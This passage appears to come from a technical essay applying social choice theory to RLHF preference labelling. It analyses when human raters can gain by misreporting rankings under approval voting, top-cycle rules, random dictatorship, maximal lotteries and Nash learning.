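A single hostile rater can undo this by ranking the worst response alone in first place, which forces it into the choice set. His ranking is honest if he really wants that response to win. Otherwise, Kelly-strategyproofness guarantees only that lying brings him no sure gain, and the lie may still harm other raters.

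Requiring a minimum number of first places would keep out responses that only a few raters rank first, but it would also let raters gain by misreporting their rankings. Suppose the rule returns every response with at least five first places. Of 100 raters, 93 rank $a$ first, four rank $b$ first and three rank $c \succ b \succ a$, so the rule returns $\{a\}$. If one of the last three falsely ranks $b$ first, the rule returns $\{a,b\}$. He prefers $b$ to $a$, so he gains by Kelly's standard, even though all the rankings are strict.

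### Approving or rejecting each response

The obstacles disappear if each rater divides the responses into good and bad and is indifferent within each class. Under approval voting, raters approve as many responses as they like, and the rule returns those with the most approvals. A rater with such preferences can lie only by withholding approval from a good response or approving a bad one, and neither can help a good response overtake a bad one.

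Brandt and colleagues note that approval voting on two-level preferences also passes Fishburn's test and is both pairwise and Pareto-optimal. Vorsatz, in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, proves that it is the only anonymous, neutral, strategyproof and strictly monotone rule on such preferences, and presents the result as an extension of May's theorem on majority vote. Brandl and Peters (2022), in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, give eight more characterisations, all of which require consistent choices across different electorates.

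Approval voting might fit easily into existing training methods. When all reports have two levels, the margin of $a$ over $b$ is the number of approvals for $a$ minus the number for $b$. If ties count as half a win, the Borda count therefore ranks responses by approvals, and so does the Bradley-Terry fit under its idealised conditions.

The labelling form must also have only two levels. Suppose a rater likes $a$ and $b$ equally and dislikes $c$ and $d$ equally. An honest report puts $a$ two points ahead of $c$ in the Borda count. If the form lets him report $a \succ b \succ d \succ c$, he can put $a$ three points ahead.

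Such a form does not make people's preferences two-level, though. *Voting with Ties* assumes that they are, and *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) points out that approval voting is no longer strategyproof when voters' preferences are finer. Suppose a rater ranks $a \succ b \succ c$, and the others have given $a$ and $b$ five approvals each and $c$ four. Approving only $a$ gives $\{a\}$, which he prefers to the $\{a,b\}$ he would get by approving both. If the others have instead given $a$ three approvals and $b$ and $c$ five each, he does better by approving $b$ as well, because the result is then $\{b\}$ rather than $\{b,c\}$. His best report therefore depends on the others' approvals, although neither report reverses his ranking.

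Tie rates give a rough test of whether real preferences have two levels. If a rater approves a share $q$ of possible responses and rejects the rest, two independently drawn responses tie with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least one half. In the data of Petrova and colleagues, ties were far rarer than that in judgments about the overall winner, but more common in judgments about trust, ethics and safety. The bound is only approximate for these data because the responses came from different models. Still, overall quality seems to have more than two levels. Judgments of safety may be closer to two-level, though a high tie rate does not prove it. Approval voting looks most suitable for questions such as whether a response is harmful or whether a calculation is correct.

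### Relaxing Pareto-optimality

A developer can also keep finer preferences and require only weak Pareto-optimality, which makes a rule drop a response only if every rater strictly prefers the same other response to it. Brandt and colleagues observe that the rule returning all weakly Pareto-optimal responses is pairwise and Kelly-strategyproof. A developer who has only half-win shares can therefore use this rule, dropping a response only if its share against some rival is zero. The omninomination rule is also weakly Pareto-optimal, and it passes even Fishburn's test with ties.

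This escape places no restrictions on the raters, but it keeps even larger sets of responses. Suppose that ten raters compare $a$ and $b$, and that each independently has a 30% chance of seeing a tie and otherwise prefers $a$. The Pareto rule drops $b$ unless all ten see a tie, so it almost always drops $b$. The weaker rule drops $b$ because of $a$ only if no rater sees a tie, which happens 2.8% of the time.

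### Counting fewer lies as manipulation

The top cycle passes Nehring's more lenient test even with ties, but that test does not count lies that raters have good reason to tell. Lederer proves that versions of the top cycle and the bipartisan set pass a stricter test, even with ties. This test is between Nehring's and Kelly's in strictness. It counts a lie as successful only if the rater strictly prefers every new winner to every old one, except that the two sets may share one response. With strict rankings, it is the same as Kelly's test.

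A rater has a sure gain from lying under these rules only if he is exactly indifferent between some new winner and a different old one, as rater 3 was in the tied cycle. If rater 3 slightly preferred $c$ to $a$, his gain would be uncertain, but he might still lie, giving up a chance of $c$ to avoid $b$. Rating data cannot justify the weaker test, because whether a rater acts on such a gain depends on his motives, not his ranking.

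### Fixing the ties in advance

Brandt notes that his theorem on set-monotonic rules still holds if each person's ties are fixed in advance and only the order of the remaining pairs can vary. His example is a matching market, in which people typically care only about their own partner and so are indifferent between matchings that give them the same partner. Everyone knows where these ties are, so nobody can misreport them.

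A developer could create similar conditions by grouping responses that differ only in trivial wording and asking raters to rank the groups. If every rater is indifferent within groups and never between them, the rankings of groups are strict, and the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the other selective rules are Kelly-strategyproof again. This condition seems plausible for mathematics problems where raters care only about the final answer and strictly rank the wrong ones.

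It is less plausible for open-ended questions, because raters differ in what they notice. In the question about the sky, rater 1 prefers the orderly physics to the muddled version, while rater 3 is indifferent between them. The developer could record each rater's ties separately, but he would first have to find out what they are. If he asked, a rater could misreport his ties at that stage instead.

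## Turning a set of responses into one training signal

A set-valued rule may return $\{a,b,c\}$ without scores, but a deployed model gives one answer to each request. The developer must therefore convert the set into rewards or target probabilities. The rule and the conversion together assign a policy to every profile. Since raters care about the policy, a guarantee about the set protects the developer only if it still holds after the conversion.

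### Three conversions

The developer could give every chosen response the same reward and every other response zero. Under the formula for the optimal policy, which Halpern and colleagues also use, two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. Suppose that model produces $a$ 35% of the time, $b$ 5% and $c$ 60%. If the choice set is $\{a,b,c\}$, training changes nothing. If it is $\{a,b\}$, hard training makes the model produce $a$ seven times as often as $b$. Ties are therefore settled by the starting model's probabilities, although nobody chose that model for this purpose. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) compare a pretrained model to a random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote the training text, weighted by how much they wrote.

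Uniform soft targets remove the starting model's influence. For a choice set $S$, the developer trains the policy to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

and the best policy gives each chosen response a probability of $1/|S|$. The shares now depend on how many near-copies the set contains. If three of four chosen responses are rewordings of one answer, that answer gets 75% of the output. A rule such as the minimal covering set resists clones when it selects the set, but an even split brings the problem back.

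The developer could also pick one member of the set by a fixed order, such as shortest first, and reward only that response. Setting the deployed model to always return its most likely answer has much the same effect, whatever the training targets were.

### A fixed order that raters know

Using a fixed order to pick one response from the winning set turns an anonymous set-valued rule into an anonymous single-valued rule. If at least three responses can win, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again, so some rater can gain by lying on some profile.

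The strict circular profile is one such case for the top cycle. Raters 1, 2 and 3 rank $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ c \succ a$ and $c \succ a \succ b$, and the top cycle is $\{a,b,c\}$. If the developer always takes the first member in alphabetical order, the model produces $a$, which rater 2 likes least. By reporting $c \succ b \succ a$, rater 2 makes $c$ the Condorcet winner and gets his second choice. Kelly's test does not count this lie as a gain because the honest set included $b$, which rater 2 prefers to $c$, but rater 2 knows that the developer would never have picked $b$ from that set.

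### What a lie is worth under an even draw

Suppose instead that the developer uses uniform soft targets, and that rater 3 values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.9 and $b$ at 0. An honest report gives him

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0}{3} \approx 0.63.$$

If he reports $a \succ c \succ b$, the top cycle is $\{a\}$ and he gets 0.9. The top cycle passes Kelly's test on strict rankings, but the lie still raises the value he gets by almost half. With $c$ worth 1 and $b$ worth 0, he gains from lying whenever he values $a$ at more than one half, so his preference need not be unusual.

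With equal rewards, his gain depends on the starting model and on how hard the developer trains. Let $p_b$ and $p_c$ be the honest policy's probabilities of $b$ and $c$. If training after the lie leaves only $a$, he gains

$$0.9\,p_b - 0.1\,p_c,$$

which is positive unless $c$ is at least nine times as likely as $b$. In the starting model with shares of 35%, 5% and 60%, $c$ is twelve times as likely, so honesty gives him 0.915 and he has no reason to lie. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often, the lie always pays. When the reward multiplied by $\beta$ is 1, it raises his result from 0.63 to 0.73, and when that product is 5, to 0.89.

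### Why no fair rule is safe under these draws

With at least three responses and three raters, no anonymous and Pareto-optimal rule is safe under an even draw if raters can be indifferent between responses. A developer therefore can't make an even draw safe by switching to another such rule. Brandt and colleagues derive this result in *Voting with Ties* from their theorem on Fishburn's test, which suits an unknown chairman.

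The same theorem covers giving every response in the set an equal reward. Fishburn's test also applies to a rater who knows that the developer will draw from the set in proportion to some fixed probabilities but does not know what they are. With equal rewards and hard training, those probabilities come from the starting model. An even draw is the special case in which they are all equal.

The full proof checks 89 possible lies. If the rule must also be neutral, five lies are enough, and the impossibility already holds with two raters.

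| Profile | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Choice set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a \succ b \succ c$ | $b \succ a \succ c$ | $\{a,b\}$ |
| 2 | $a \succ b \succ c$ | $b \sim c \succ a$ | $\{a,b\}$ |
| 3 | $a \succ b \sim c$ | $b \sim c \succ a$ | none possible |

On profile 1, swapping the two raters has the same effect as swapping the names $a$ and $b$, so the rule must return both $a$ and $b$ or neither. Everyone prefers $b$ to $c$, which leaves only $\{a,b\}$.

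On profile 2, $b$ dominates $c$. If the rule returned $\{a\}$, rater 2 would get only his worst response and could get $\{a,b\}$ by switching to his report from profile 1. If it returned $\{b\}$, rater 2 could gain on profile 1, where he ranks $b$ first, by switching to his report from profile 2. The rule must therefore return $\{a,b\}$ again.

Exchanging the names $b$ and $c$ leaves profile 3 unchanged, so the rule must return $\{a\}$, $\{b,c\}$ or $\{a,b,c\}$. If it returned $\{b,c\}$ or $\{a,b,c\}$, rater 1 could gain by pretending to prefer $b$ to $c$, which would change the result to $\{a,b\}$. If it returned $\{a\}$, rater 1 could gain on profile 2 by pretending to be indifferent between $b$ and $c$, so all three sets are ruled out.

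Kelly's test is enough for every step except the one from $\{a,b,c\}$ to $\{a,b\}$, which is the lie in Feldman's example.

If the developer insists on even draws, giving up anonymity hardly helps. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* proves that when raters can report ties and there are at least three responses and at least three raters, any Pareto-optimal rule that is safe under an even draw always draws from the favourites of one or two fixed raters.

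Giving up full Pareto-optimality helps more. The omninomination rule returns every rater's favourites, so a rater who lies cannot remove anything the others nominated. He can only withhold some of his own favourites or add responses he likes less, and either change lowers the chance that the draw picks one of his favourites. No single lie therefore helps him under every utility function that fits his ranking, even with ties, though a lie may still help under some. Suppose he values $c$ at 1, $d$ at 0.99 and $x$ at 0, and everyone else nominates $x$. If he is honest, the draw is equally likely to pick $c$ or $x$, which is worth 0.5 to him on average. If he declares $c$ and $d$ joint first, the draw is equally likely to pick any of the three, which is worth 0.66.

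### Whether raters can stay ignorant

Kelly's guarantee protects the developer only if the rater knows nothing about the lottery and does not guess its probabilities. Being unsure which lottery the developer uses is not enough, because a rater who maximises expected utility can average over the possibilities. If rater 3 has no reason to think one member of $\{a,b,c\}$ likelier than another, he gives each a probability of one third and arrives at 0.63 against 0.9, the same figures he would get if he had read the training code.

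A rater can also collect data instead of guessing. If he gives the trained model the same prompt 300 times, he can estimate a probability of one third to within about five percentage points. The developer probably uses the same conversion for every prompt, so what the rater learns from one round of training helps him in the next. If the rewards are equal, he may not have to wait for the trained model, because the starting model determines the tie-break and may already be public.

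Keeping the order secret doesn't solve this. If the order follows one fixed criterion, such as length, repeated sampling will tend to reveal it. If the developer draws a new random order for every prompt, the rater can't predict which member of a choice set will come first, but he knows that each is equally likely to.

Chance in the training process can also break ties, because a learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly equal scores and hard training magnifies the difference. With $\beta = 20$, an accidental lead of 0.1 makes one response more than seven times as likely as another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small model by ordinary RLHF on labels from three simulated voters whose colour preferences formed a cycle. It settled on green every time, a choice they regard as arbitrary. But a rater who knows only that the winner will be arbitrary can again treat the outcome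 as close to an even draw, so chance in training may not hide the tie-break any better.

Ignorance is most plausible for someone who labels once and never uses the model. That person also has the least reason to game it.

### Random dictatorship

Since raters can learn the probabilities, the developer might choose a rule that raters cannot game even when they know them. One such rule is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws one rater at random and follows that rater's favourite. On the circular profile this gives each response a probability of one third, the same policy as an even draw from the top cycle. But if rater 3 now reports $a \succ c \succ b$, the policy produces $a$ two thirds of the time and $b$ one third of the time, and his result falls from 0.63 to 0.6. He cannot gain by misreporting, because his report matters only when the developer draws him, and then he does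 best by naming his true favourite.

Gibbard's theorem of 1977 shows that, with strict rankings and at least three responses, random dictatorships (possibly with unequal chances for the raters) are the only Pareto-optimal randomised rules under which no rater can do better by lying, whatever their utility function. Collecting ratings instead of rankings would not help, because a theorem by Aanund Hylland, cited by Brandt and colleagues, leads to the same rules when raters know the probabilities and have definite utilities.

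Random dictatorship ignores compromises. If one rater ranks $a \succ b \succ c$, another ranks $c \succ b \succ a$, and both value their middle response at 0.9, the rule never produces $b$, so each rater gets 0.5 on average instead of 0.9. Giving up Pareto-optimality does little to help majority winners. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* cites a result that no rule meeting Gibbard's standard can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above $2/m$, which is 10% for $m = 20$ responses.

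Random serial dictatorship can handle ties in a rater's ranking. The developer draws a random order of raters, keeps the first rater's favourite responses, lets the second choose among those, and so on. No rater can gain by misreporting under any fixed order, so none can gain under a random one. The rule is also anonymous, neutral and Pareto-optimal.

However, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer cannot run random dictatorship on pooled pairwise labels. Suppose two raters rank $a \succ b \succ c$ and $c \succ b \succ a$. They split one to one on every pair, and so do two raters who rank $b \succ a \succ c$ and $c \succ a \succ b$. The pooled labels are therefore identical, but random dictatorship should produce $a$ half the time in the first case and never in the second.

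### Weaker tests for lotteries

By Gibbard's standard, a lie succeeds if it benefits the rater under even one utility function that fits their ranking. Theorists have tried to find better rules by using standards that count fewer lies as successes.

In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and colleagues apply Kelly's test to the set of responses that have any chance of being chosen. Their results on sets then carry over, with "has some chance" in place of "is chosen". For example, suppose there are three or more responses and a Pareto-optimal rule uses only the number of raters who prefer each response to each other response. If the rule passes the test, it must give some chance to at least one of each rater's favourites.

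A language model can meet this requirement by giving a response a very small probability. If one rater in a thousand likes a terrible response best, 0.1% is enough, whereas an even draw from a set of two would give that response 50%. But the test also protects the developer less when it is applied to a language model. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the probability of a response that the starting model can produce never falls to exactly zero, so a lie leaves the set of possible responses unchanged. Ordinary RLHF passes the test for this reason alone, even though the earlier lie with 18 labels raised rater 3's favourite from 3% to 90% of the output.

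Weak strategyproofness takes the probabilities into account. A lie violates it only if the lie raises the rater's expected utility for every utility function that fits his ranking. That is, for each response $x$, the lie must not lower the chance of getting a response at least as good as $x$, and must raise it for some $x$.

For strict rankings, *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* identifies a large class of weakly strategyproof rules. Each rule gives every response a score and a probability proportional to that score. When a rater moves $y$ up past its neighbour $x$, $y$'s score must not fall and no third response's score may change. If $y$'s score stays the same, $x$'s must too. The proof has three cases, depending on how a lie changes the sum of the scores. If the sum rises, the rater's favourite loses probability, because its score cannot have risen. If the sum falls,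 his worst response gains probability. If the sum stays the same, the best response whose score changes must lose probability. In each case, he does not gain under at least one utility function consistent with his ranking.

The number of majority contests a response wins is such a score, and so is any power of it. Higher powers more strongly favour the response with the most wins, so a developer can come as close as he likes to always choosing it. He could do this by setting the reward to the logarithm of the number of wins and using $\beta$ as the power.

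The Borda count also meets the conditions, and so does $e^{\beta r}$ when the reward $r$ is the Borda count. A developer who trained on the counts themselves, instead of on fitted Bradley-Terry scores, would therefore have a weakly strategyproof method for strict rankings. This guarantee may mean little, as the lie with 18 labels shows. Rater 3 truly ranks $b \succ a \succ c \succ d$ but puts $a$ last. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that produces all four responses equally often, the policy changes as follows.

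| | $b$ | $a$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 27% | 73% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Rater 3 lying | 70% | 26% | 3.5% | 0.17% |

The lie does not count as manipulation because it makes his worst response, $d$, slightly more likely, and he might dislike $d$ enough to regret lying. But if he values $b$ at 1, $a$ at 0.6 and the others at almost nothing, lying raises his expected value from 0.70 to 0.86.

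Even this lenient test rules out some natural designs. If there are at least five responses and an odd number of raters, also at least five, then drawing uniformly from the set chosen by a Pareto-optimal Condorcet extension is never weakly strategyproof. This excludes uniform soft targets over the uncovered set, the minimal covering set, the bipartisan set or the essential set, even though all four rules are Kelly-strategyproof on strict rankings.

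The prospects are worse when raters' rankings can contain ties. With enough responses and raters, no Condorcet extension is then weakly strategyproof, whether or not it uses chance. Brandl and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with at least four responses and four raters, no anonymous and neutral rule that selects lotteries is both weakly strategyproof and efficient. A lottery is efficient here if no other lottery would be at least as good for everyone, whatever their utilities, and better for someone. The original proof used 47 profiles and took 14 pages, but a newer one needs only 13 profiles. The theorem doesn't rule out random serial dictatorship, because that rule meets the ordinary Pareto condition but not this stronger one.

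### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The essential set comes with probabilities of its own, so a developer who uses it needn't invent a tie-break. Write $m(x,y)$ for the majority margin of $x$ over $y$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if

$$\sum_x \sum_y p(x)\,q(y)\,m(x,y) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q.$$

If we draw one response from $p$ and one from any other lottery, the raters support the first at least as much as the second on average. $p$ is also a best strategy in the two-player game that defines the essential set, which consists of every response that some maximal lottery can produce.

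Suppose two raters rank $a \succ b \succ c$, two rank $b \succ c \succ a$, and one ranks $c \succ a \succ b$. Then $a$ beats $b$ by 1, $b$ beats $c$ by 3, and $c$ beats $a$ by 1. The maximal lottery gives $a$ 60% and the other two 20% each. Against this mixture, $b$ loses to $a$ by 1 with probability 0.6 and beats $c$ by 3 with probability 0.2, so its average margin is zero. The same is true of $a$ and $c$. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, gets all the probability.

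Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a policy to do as well as possible against the policy that would beat it most often, instead of fitting a score to each response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if a tie counts as half a vote for each response. They also show that the solution is the same when the form has no tie button, provided that indifferent people choose at random.

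The experiments used a version in which the policy competes with itself. At each step it produces several responses, and the reward for each is the average share of people who prefer it to the others. A response's reward therefore depends on what else the policy produces. In a cycle where $c$ beats $a$, for example, producing $a$ too often raises the reward for $c$.

They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours. With the three-voter cycle, the model produced each colour about a third of the time. In another test, two voters ranked red above green above blue, and three ranked blue above red above green. The model produced red, the Borda winner, after ordinary RLHF, but blue, which a majority ranked first, after the self-play method. The experiments did not include voters who misreported their preferences.

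Such voters would easily find chances to gain by misreporting their preferences. On the strict circular profile, every method in the table below gives each response a third if everyone is honest, so rater 3 gets 0.63. The last column shows what he gets if he reports $a \succ c \succ b$ instead.

| Method | Policy after the lie | Value to rater 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw from the top cycle | $a$ always | 0.90 |
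| Maximal lottery | $a$ always | 0.90 |
| In proportion to contests won, squared | $a$ 80%, $b$ 20% | 0.72 |
| In proportion to contests won | $a$ 67%, $b$ 33% | 0.60 |
| Random dictatorship | $a$ 67%, $b$ 33% | 0.60 |
| Even draw from all favourites | $a$ 50%, $b$ 50% | 0.45 |

The lie benefits the rater most under the two methods that let a narrow majority decide everything. Kim and colleagues point out that under maximal lotteries, when there are only two responses, the one that just over half the raters prefer is chosen every time, so a tiny shift in the group's opinion can switch the policy entirely from one response to the other.

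Rater 3's gain depends on how much he values $a$, but under maximal lotteries, some lies benefit a rater whatever his utility function. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* proves that, with five or more responses, no neutral rule based on margins is both Pareto-optimal and weakly strategyproof. The following example comes from that proof, though maximal lotteries fail weak strategyproofness even with four responses.

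| Rater | True ranking | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a \succ b \succ d \succ c$ | the same |
| 2 | $b \succ c \succ d \succ a$ | $b \succ c \succ a \succ d$ |
| 3 | $d \succ c \succ a \succ b$ | the same |

If everyone is honest, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $d$ and $d$ beats $a$, and the lottery gives each a one-third chance. Response $c$ gets no chance because it beats only $a$. When rater 2 moves his last choice $a$ above $d$, $a$ beats $d$. Now $d$ beats only $c$, and the lottery gives a one-third chance each to $a$, $b$ and $c$. Rater 2 has swapped a one-third chance of $d$ for a one-third chance of $c$, which he prefers. The essential set still passes Kelly's test here, because both sets contain his favourite and his worst response. But passing the test protects against this manipulation only if he knows nothing about the tie-break, and Nash learning fixes the probabilities in advance.

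There is a good argument for maximal lotteries when labels are honest. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for developers who see only anonymous pairwise labels generated by the Bradley-Terry model. Apart from small correction terms, no method gives a better worst-case guarantee than a maximal lottery on how far a policy's average reward can fall short of the best possible. The guarantee still holds when the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Exact copies of a response do not affect the result, but near-copies can.

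When raters' preferences include ties, even a rater who knows nothing about the probabilities can manipulate Nash learning, because counting a tie as half a vote for each response reduces the labels to majority margins. In the earlier example, rater 2 ranks $b \succ a \sim c$, and his lie changes the essential set from $\{a,c\}$ to $\{a,b,c\}$. This raises the chance of his favourite from zero to a third without any loss to him.

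## Where labelling differs from voting on full rankings

The theorems so far assume that every rater ranks every response to a prompt, does so once, and cares only about which response wins. Preference labelling departs from all three assumptions. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares the two settings and discusses how their differences affect the classical results. Some of these differences matter a great deal for gaming, and not all of them make it easier.

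### One label per pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description of OpenAI's process, in which raters were given between four and nine responses to rank for each prompt. Getting a second label for every pair would double the cost, so Xiao and colleagues assume that each pair of responses gets exactly one label, though different raters may label different pairs.

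A rater who labels all the pairs for a prompt is a dictator over that prompt, so he has no reason to lie if he cares only about that prompt.

If several raters divide the pairs among themselves, a single label decides each pair. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by the number of pairs they win, which is Copeland's rule applied to the labels. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fit puts a response first if that response won all its labels, and they offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice despite the failings of the Borda count. But the theorem only guarantees that the fit agrees with the labels, which may represent the population badly because each records one person's preference. Suppose 60% of the population prefer $a$ to each of three rivals, and a different randomly drawn rater labels each pair. Then $a$ wins all three of its labels with probability $0.6^3$, or 22%.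 With eight rivals, the probability is 1.7%.

A single false label also does more damage. Suppose six raters each label one of the six pairs of four responses, and the honest labels all agree with $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$. The rater who compares $a$ with $d$ has the true ranking $b \succ a \succ c \succ d$. If he marks $d$ as better, $a$ and $b$ have two wins each and the fit gives them equal scores. The winning set changes from $\{a\}$ to $\{a,b\}$, which is a sure gain for him by Kelly's standard. With a starting model that produces the four responses equally often, $\beta = 5$ and a vanishingly small penalty on large scores, the share of $b$ in the output rises from almost zero to just under half.

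The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set keep their guarantee, because they need only one result per pair and Brandt's proof still works when a rater controls only some of the pairs. As before, the proof uses the worst member, $w$, of the set that the lie produces. It mixes the rater's two sets of labels, using the false labels on pairs where he ranks both responses at least as high as $w$ and the honest labels on the other pairs he controls. Moving to this mixture from either the honest or the false labels weakens only losers, so a set-monotonic rule would have to return two different sets for the same mixture. In the example, the lie changes the top cycle from $\{a\}$ to all four responses, including two that the rater likes less than $a$. The argument again requires strict preferences.

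The Pareto rule holds up best against ties but does worst here. With one label per pair, it drops every response that lost a comparison, and if the labels form a cycle through all the responses, none are left. To use the rule, a developer needs many labels on each pair, ideally one from every rater.

A rater usually doesn't choose which pairs he labels or see how others labelled theirs, so he may find it hard to plan a lie. But whether a rule is strategyproof doesn't depend on how hard a lie is to plan.

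### How often majorities form cycles

The selective rules return a single response whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so their usefulness depends on how often majorities form cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that with three or more raters the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that raters draw their rankings at random. The result holds when all rankings are equally likely, and also when more attractive responses tend to rank higher, provided that no response is more than a fixed factor more attractive than another.

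The theorem concerns growth in the number of responses. It does not show that a larger pool of annotators produces the cycles, as Dong and colleagues' description suggests. More annotators can remove them. Suppose each annotator has a 90% chance of preferring $a$ to any given rival. With three annotators, each rival has a 2.8% chance of beating $a$, so an average of 2.8 out of 100 rivals will beat it. With 101 annotators, practically none will.

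With three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so a list four times as long has about half the chance. A cycle is harmless if it lies below a response that beats every other response. In a simulation with only three responses, about 6% of randomly drawn divisions of the population among the six strict rankings produced a cycle. Real preference data may be more orderly than the random model, since nearly all of Seedig's examples had a Condorcet winner.

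Sampling creates further cycles. Suppose 60% of the population prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $b$ to $c$ and 60% prefer $a$ to $c$. The population's majority preferences contain no cycle, but if a separately drawn random rater labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle 24% of the time. Such cycles lead to larger choice sets, which leave more to the tie-break.

### False labels among honest errors

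ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless users among those who answer. They generate one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, and assume that a user picks the stronger model's response with probability

$$\frac12 + \eta\left(p - \frac12\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share of the population that prefers that response, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who follows the population's probabilities. The developers estimate each user's $\eta$ from their record and discard the labels of users with low estimates.

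A strategic rater could easily pass this filter. Suppose fully attentive users choose the stronger model 70% of the time, and he falsifies one label in 20 at random. He would then choose the stronger model 68% of the time, which corresponds to an attentiveness of 0.9. Over 200 labels, chance alone typically moves this share by about three percentage points, so the developers would not notice. If he falsifies as many labels in favour of the stronger model as against it, his share does not change. The filter might instead remove an honest user who prefers the weaker model's style.

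Kelly-strategyproofness holds whatever the other raters report, including their mistakes, and it doesn't depend on catching raters who lie. Labelling noise matters more to a developer who uses a manipulable rule and hopes to deter lying by inspecting the labels.

### One reward model for every prompt

A reward model learns from all prompts together, so a label on one prompt can change the scores on another. Suppose the model has a single weight, for length, and the labels so far are evenly split between short and long answers. One rater gives the last label, on a question about why the sky is blue. He would like a long answer there, which is worth 1 to him, but he wants short answers to medical questions, which are worth 3. If he labels honestly, the model scores long answers higher on both subjects and he gets 1. If he marks the short answer about the sky as better, the model scores short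 answers higher on both and he gets 3.

The labeller has a good reason to lie even though a majority vote between two responses is strategyproof. The developers asked him which of two answers about the sky he preferred, but his label decided between a brief model and a long-winded one. His label was false as an answer to their question, but it accurately reflected which model he preferred.

Linear social choice is a branch of the theory that takes the shared model into account. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) works in this setting, where each response is a point in a fixed space of features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) represents each voter as a direction in that space, and the voter ranks responses by how far they lie in that direction. The rule must return one direction for everyone, which determines the ranking of all responses,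 including those nobody labelled. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that alignment is a problem of this kind if people's utilities are weighted sums of features.

Requiring a single direction causes problems even when every rater is honest. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, no linear rule can always reproduce the Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues recount that a linear fit can also violate Pareto-optimality, ranking $b$ above $a$ although every rater prefers $a$. The same line of work adapts Copeland's rule to restore Pareto-optimality, and Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that restores it by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. Neither matching the Borda ranking nor satisfying Pareto-optimality guarantees that raters can't gain by lying, and Copeland's rule is not Kelly-strategyproof when raters can hold any ranking.

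Developers could instead train several candidate models and have raters rank them. The theorems would then apply to the choice that raters care about, and nobody would need to sacrifice one prompt for another. But ties would be hard to avoid, because a person who never asks for poems is indifferent between two models that differ only in their poems. Comparing whole models also takes far more work than comparing two answers.

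The problem disappears if labels on one prompt have no effect on others and a rater's benefits from different prompts add up, because he can then treat each prompt as a separate vote. Real reward models fall in between, depending on how finely they distinguish responses. Dong and colleagues show that a coarse representation loses information about preferences by treating different responses as the same, while a finer one exposes more cycles that no set of scores can fit. In their experiments with data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With a coarser representation, a strategic rater's false label affects more responses. An and Du list incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation among the open problems for learned voting rules.

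### Withholding labels

The no-show paradox occurs when a voter gets a better result by abstaining. In *Strategic Abstention based on Preference Extensions*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2019) give two reasons why this may be a more serious problem than lying. First, a lie that improves the result can be very hard to compute, whereas a voter can check whether abstaining helps just by working out the result without their own ballot. Second, people who think lying is wrong may see nothing wrong with abstaining.

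A set-monotonic rule provably gives no rater a sure gain from abstaining, even when rankings contain ties, as long as adding a completely indifferent rater never changes the outcome. Ties do less harm here than they do with lying, because a rater who lies can gain by breaking a tie in his own ranking, which abstaining does not let him do. In the tied cycle, rater 3, who ranks $a \sim c \succ b$, could turn $\{a,b,c\}$ into $\{a\}$ by pretending to prefer $a$ to $c$. If he abstains, $b$ beats $c$ and the other two pairs tie, so the top cycle is still $\{a,b,c\}$.

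Suppose a rater could replace the honest set $Y$ with a better set $X$ by abstaining. The general proof again uses a third ranking, which ties all the responses that are at least as good as the worst member of $X$ and leaves the rest in their honest order. This ranking lowers no member of $Y$ compared with the honest ranking, and no member of $X$ compared with complete indifference, which has the same effect as abstaining. A set-monotonic rule would therefore have to return both $Y$ and $X$ for the same ranking, which is impossible. For rules that depend only on which response wins each contest, a similar argument covers a rater who withholds some of his labels, because a missing label affects the majority margin in the same way as a tie.

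The protection holds only if raters don't know how ties will be broken, as is also true of the protection against lying. Brandl and colleagues give an example for the bipartisan set.

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | $c \succ d \succ b \succ a$ |
| 2 | $d \succ b \succ a \succ c$ |
| 3 and 4 | $a \succ c \succ d \succ b$ |
| 5 and 6 | $b \succ a \succ c \succ d$ |

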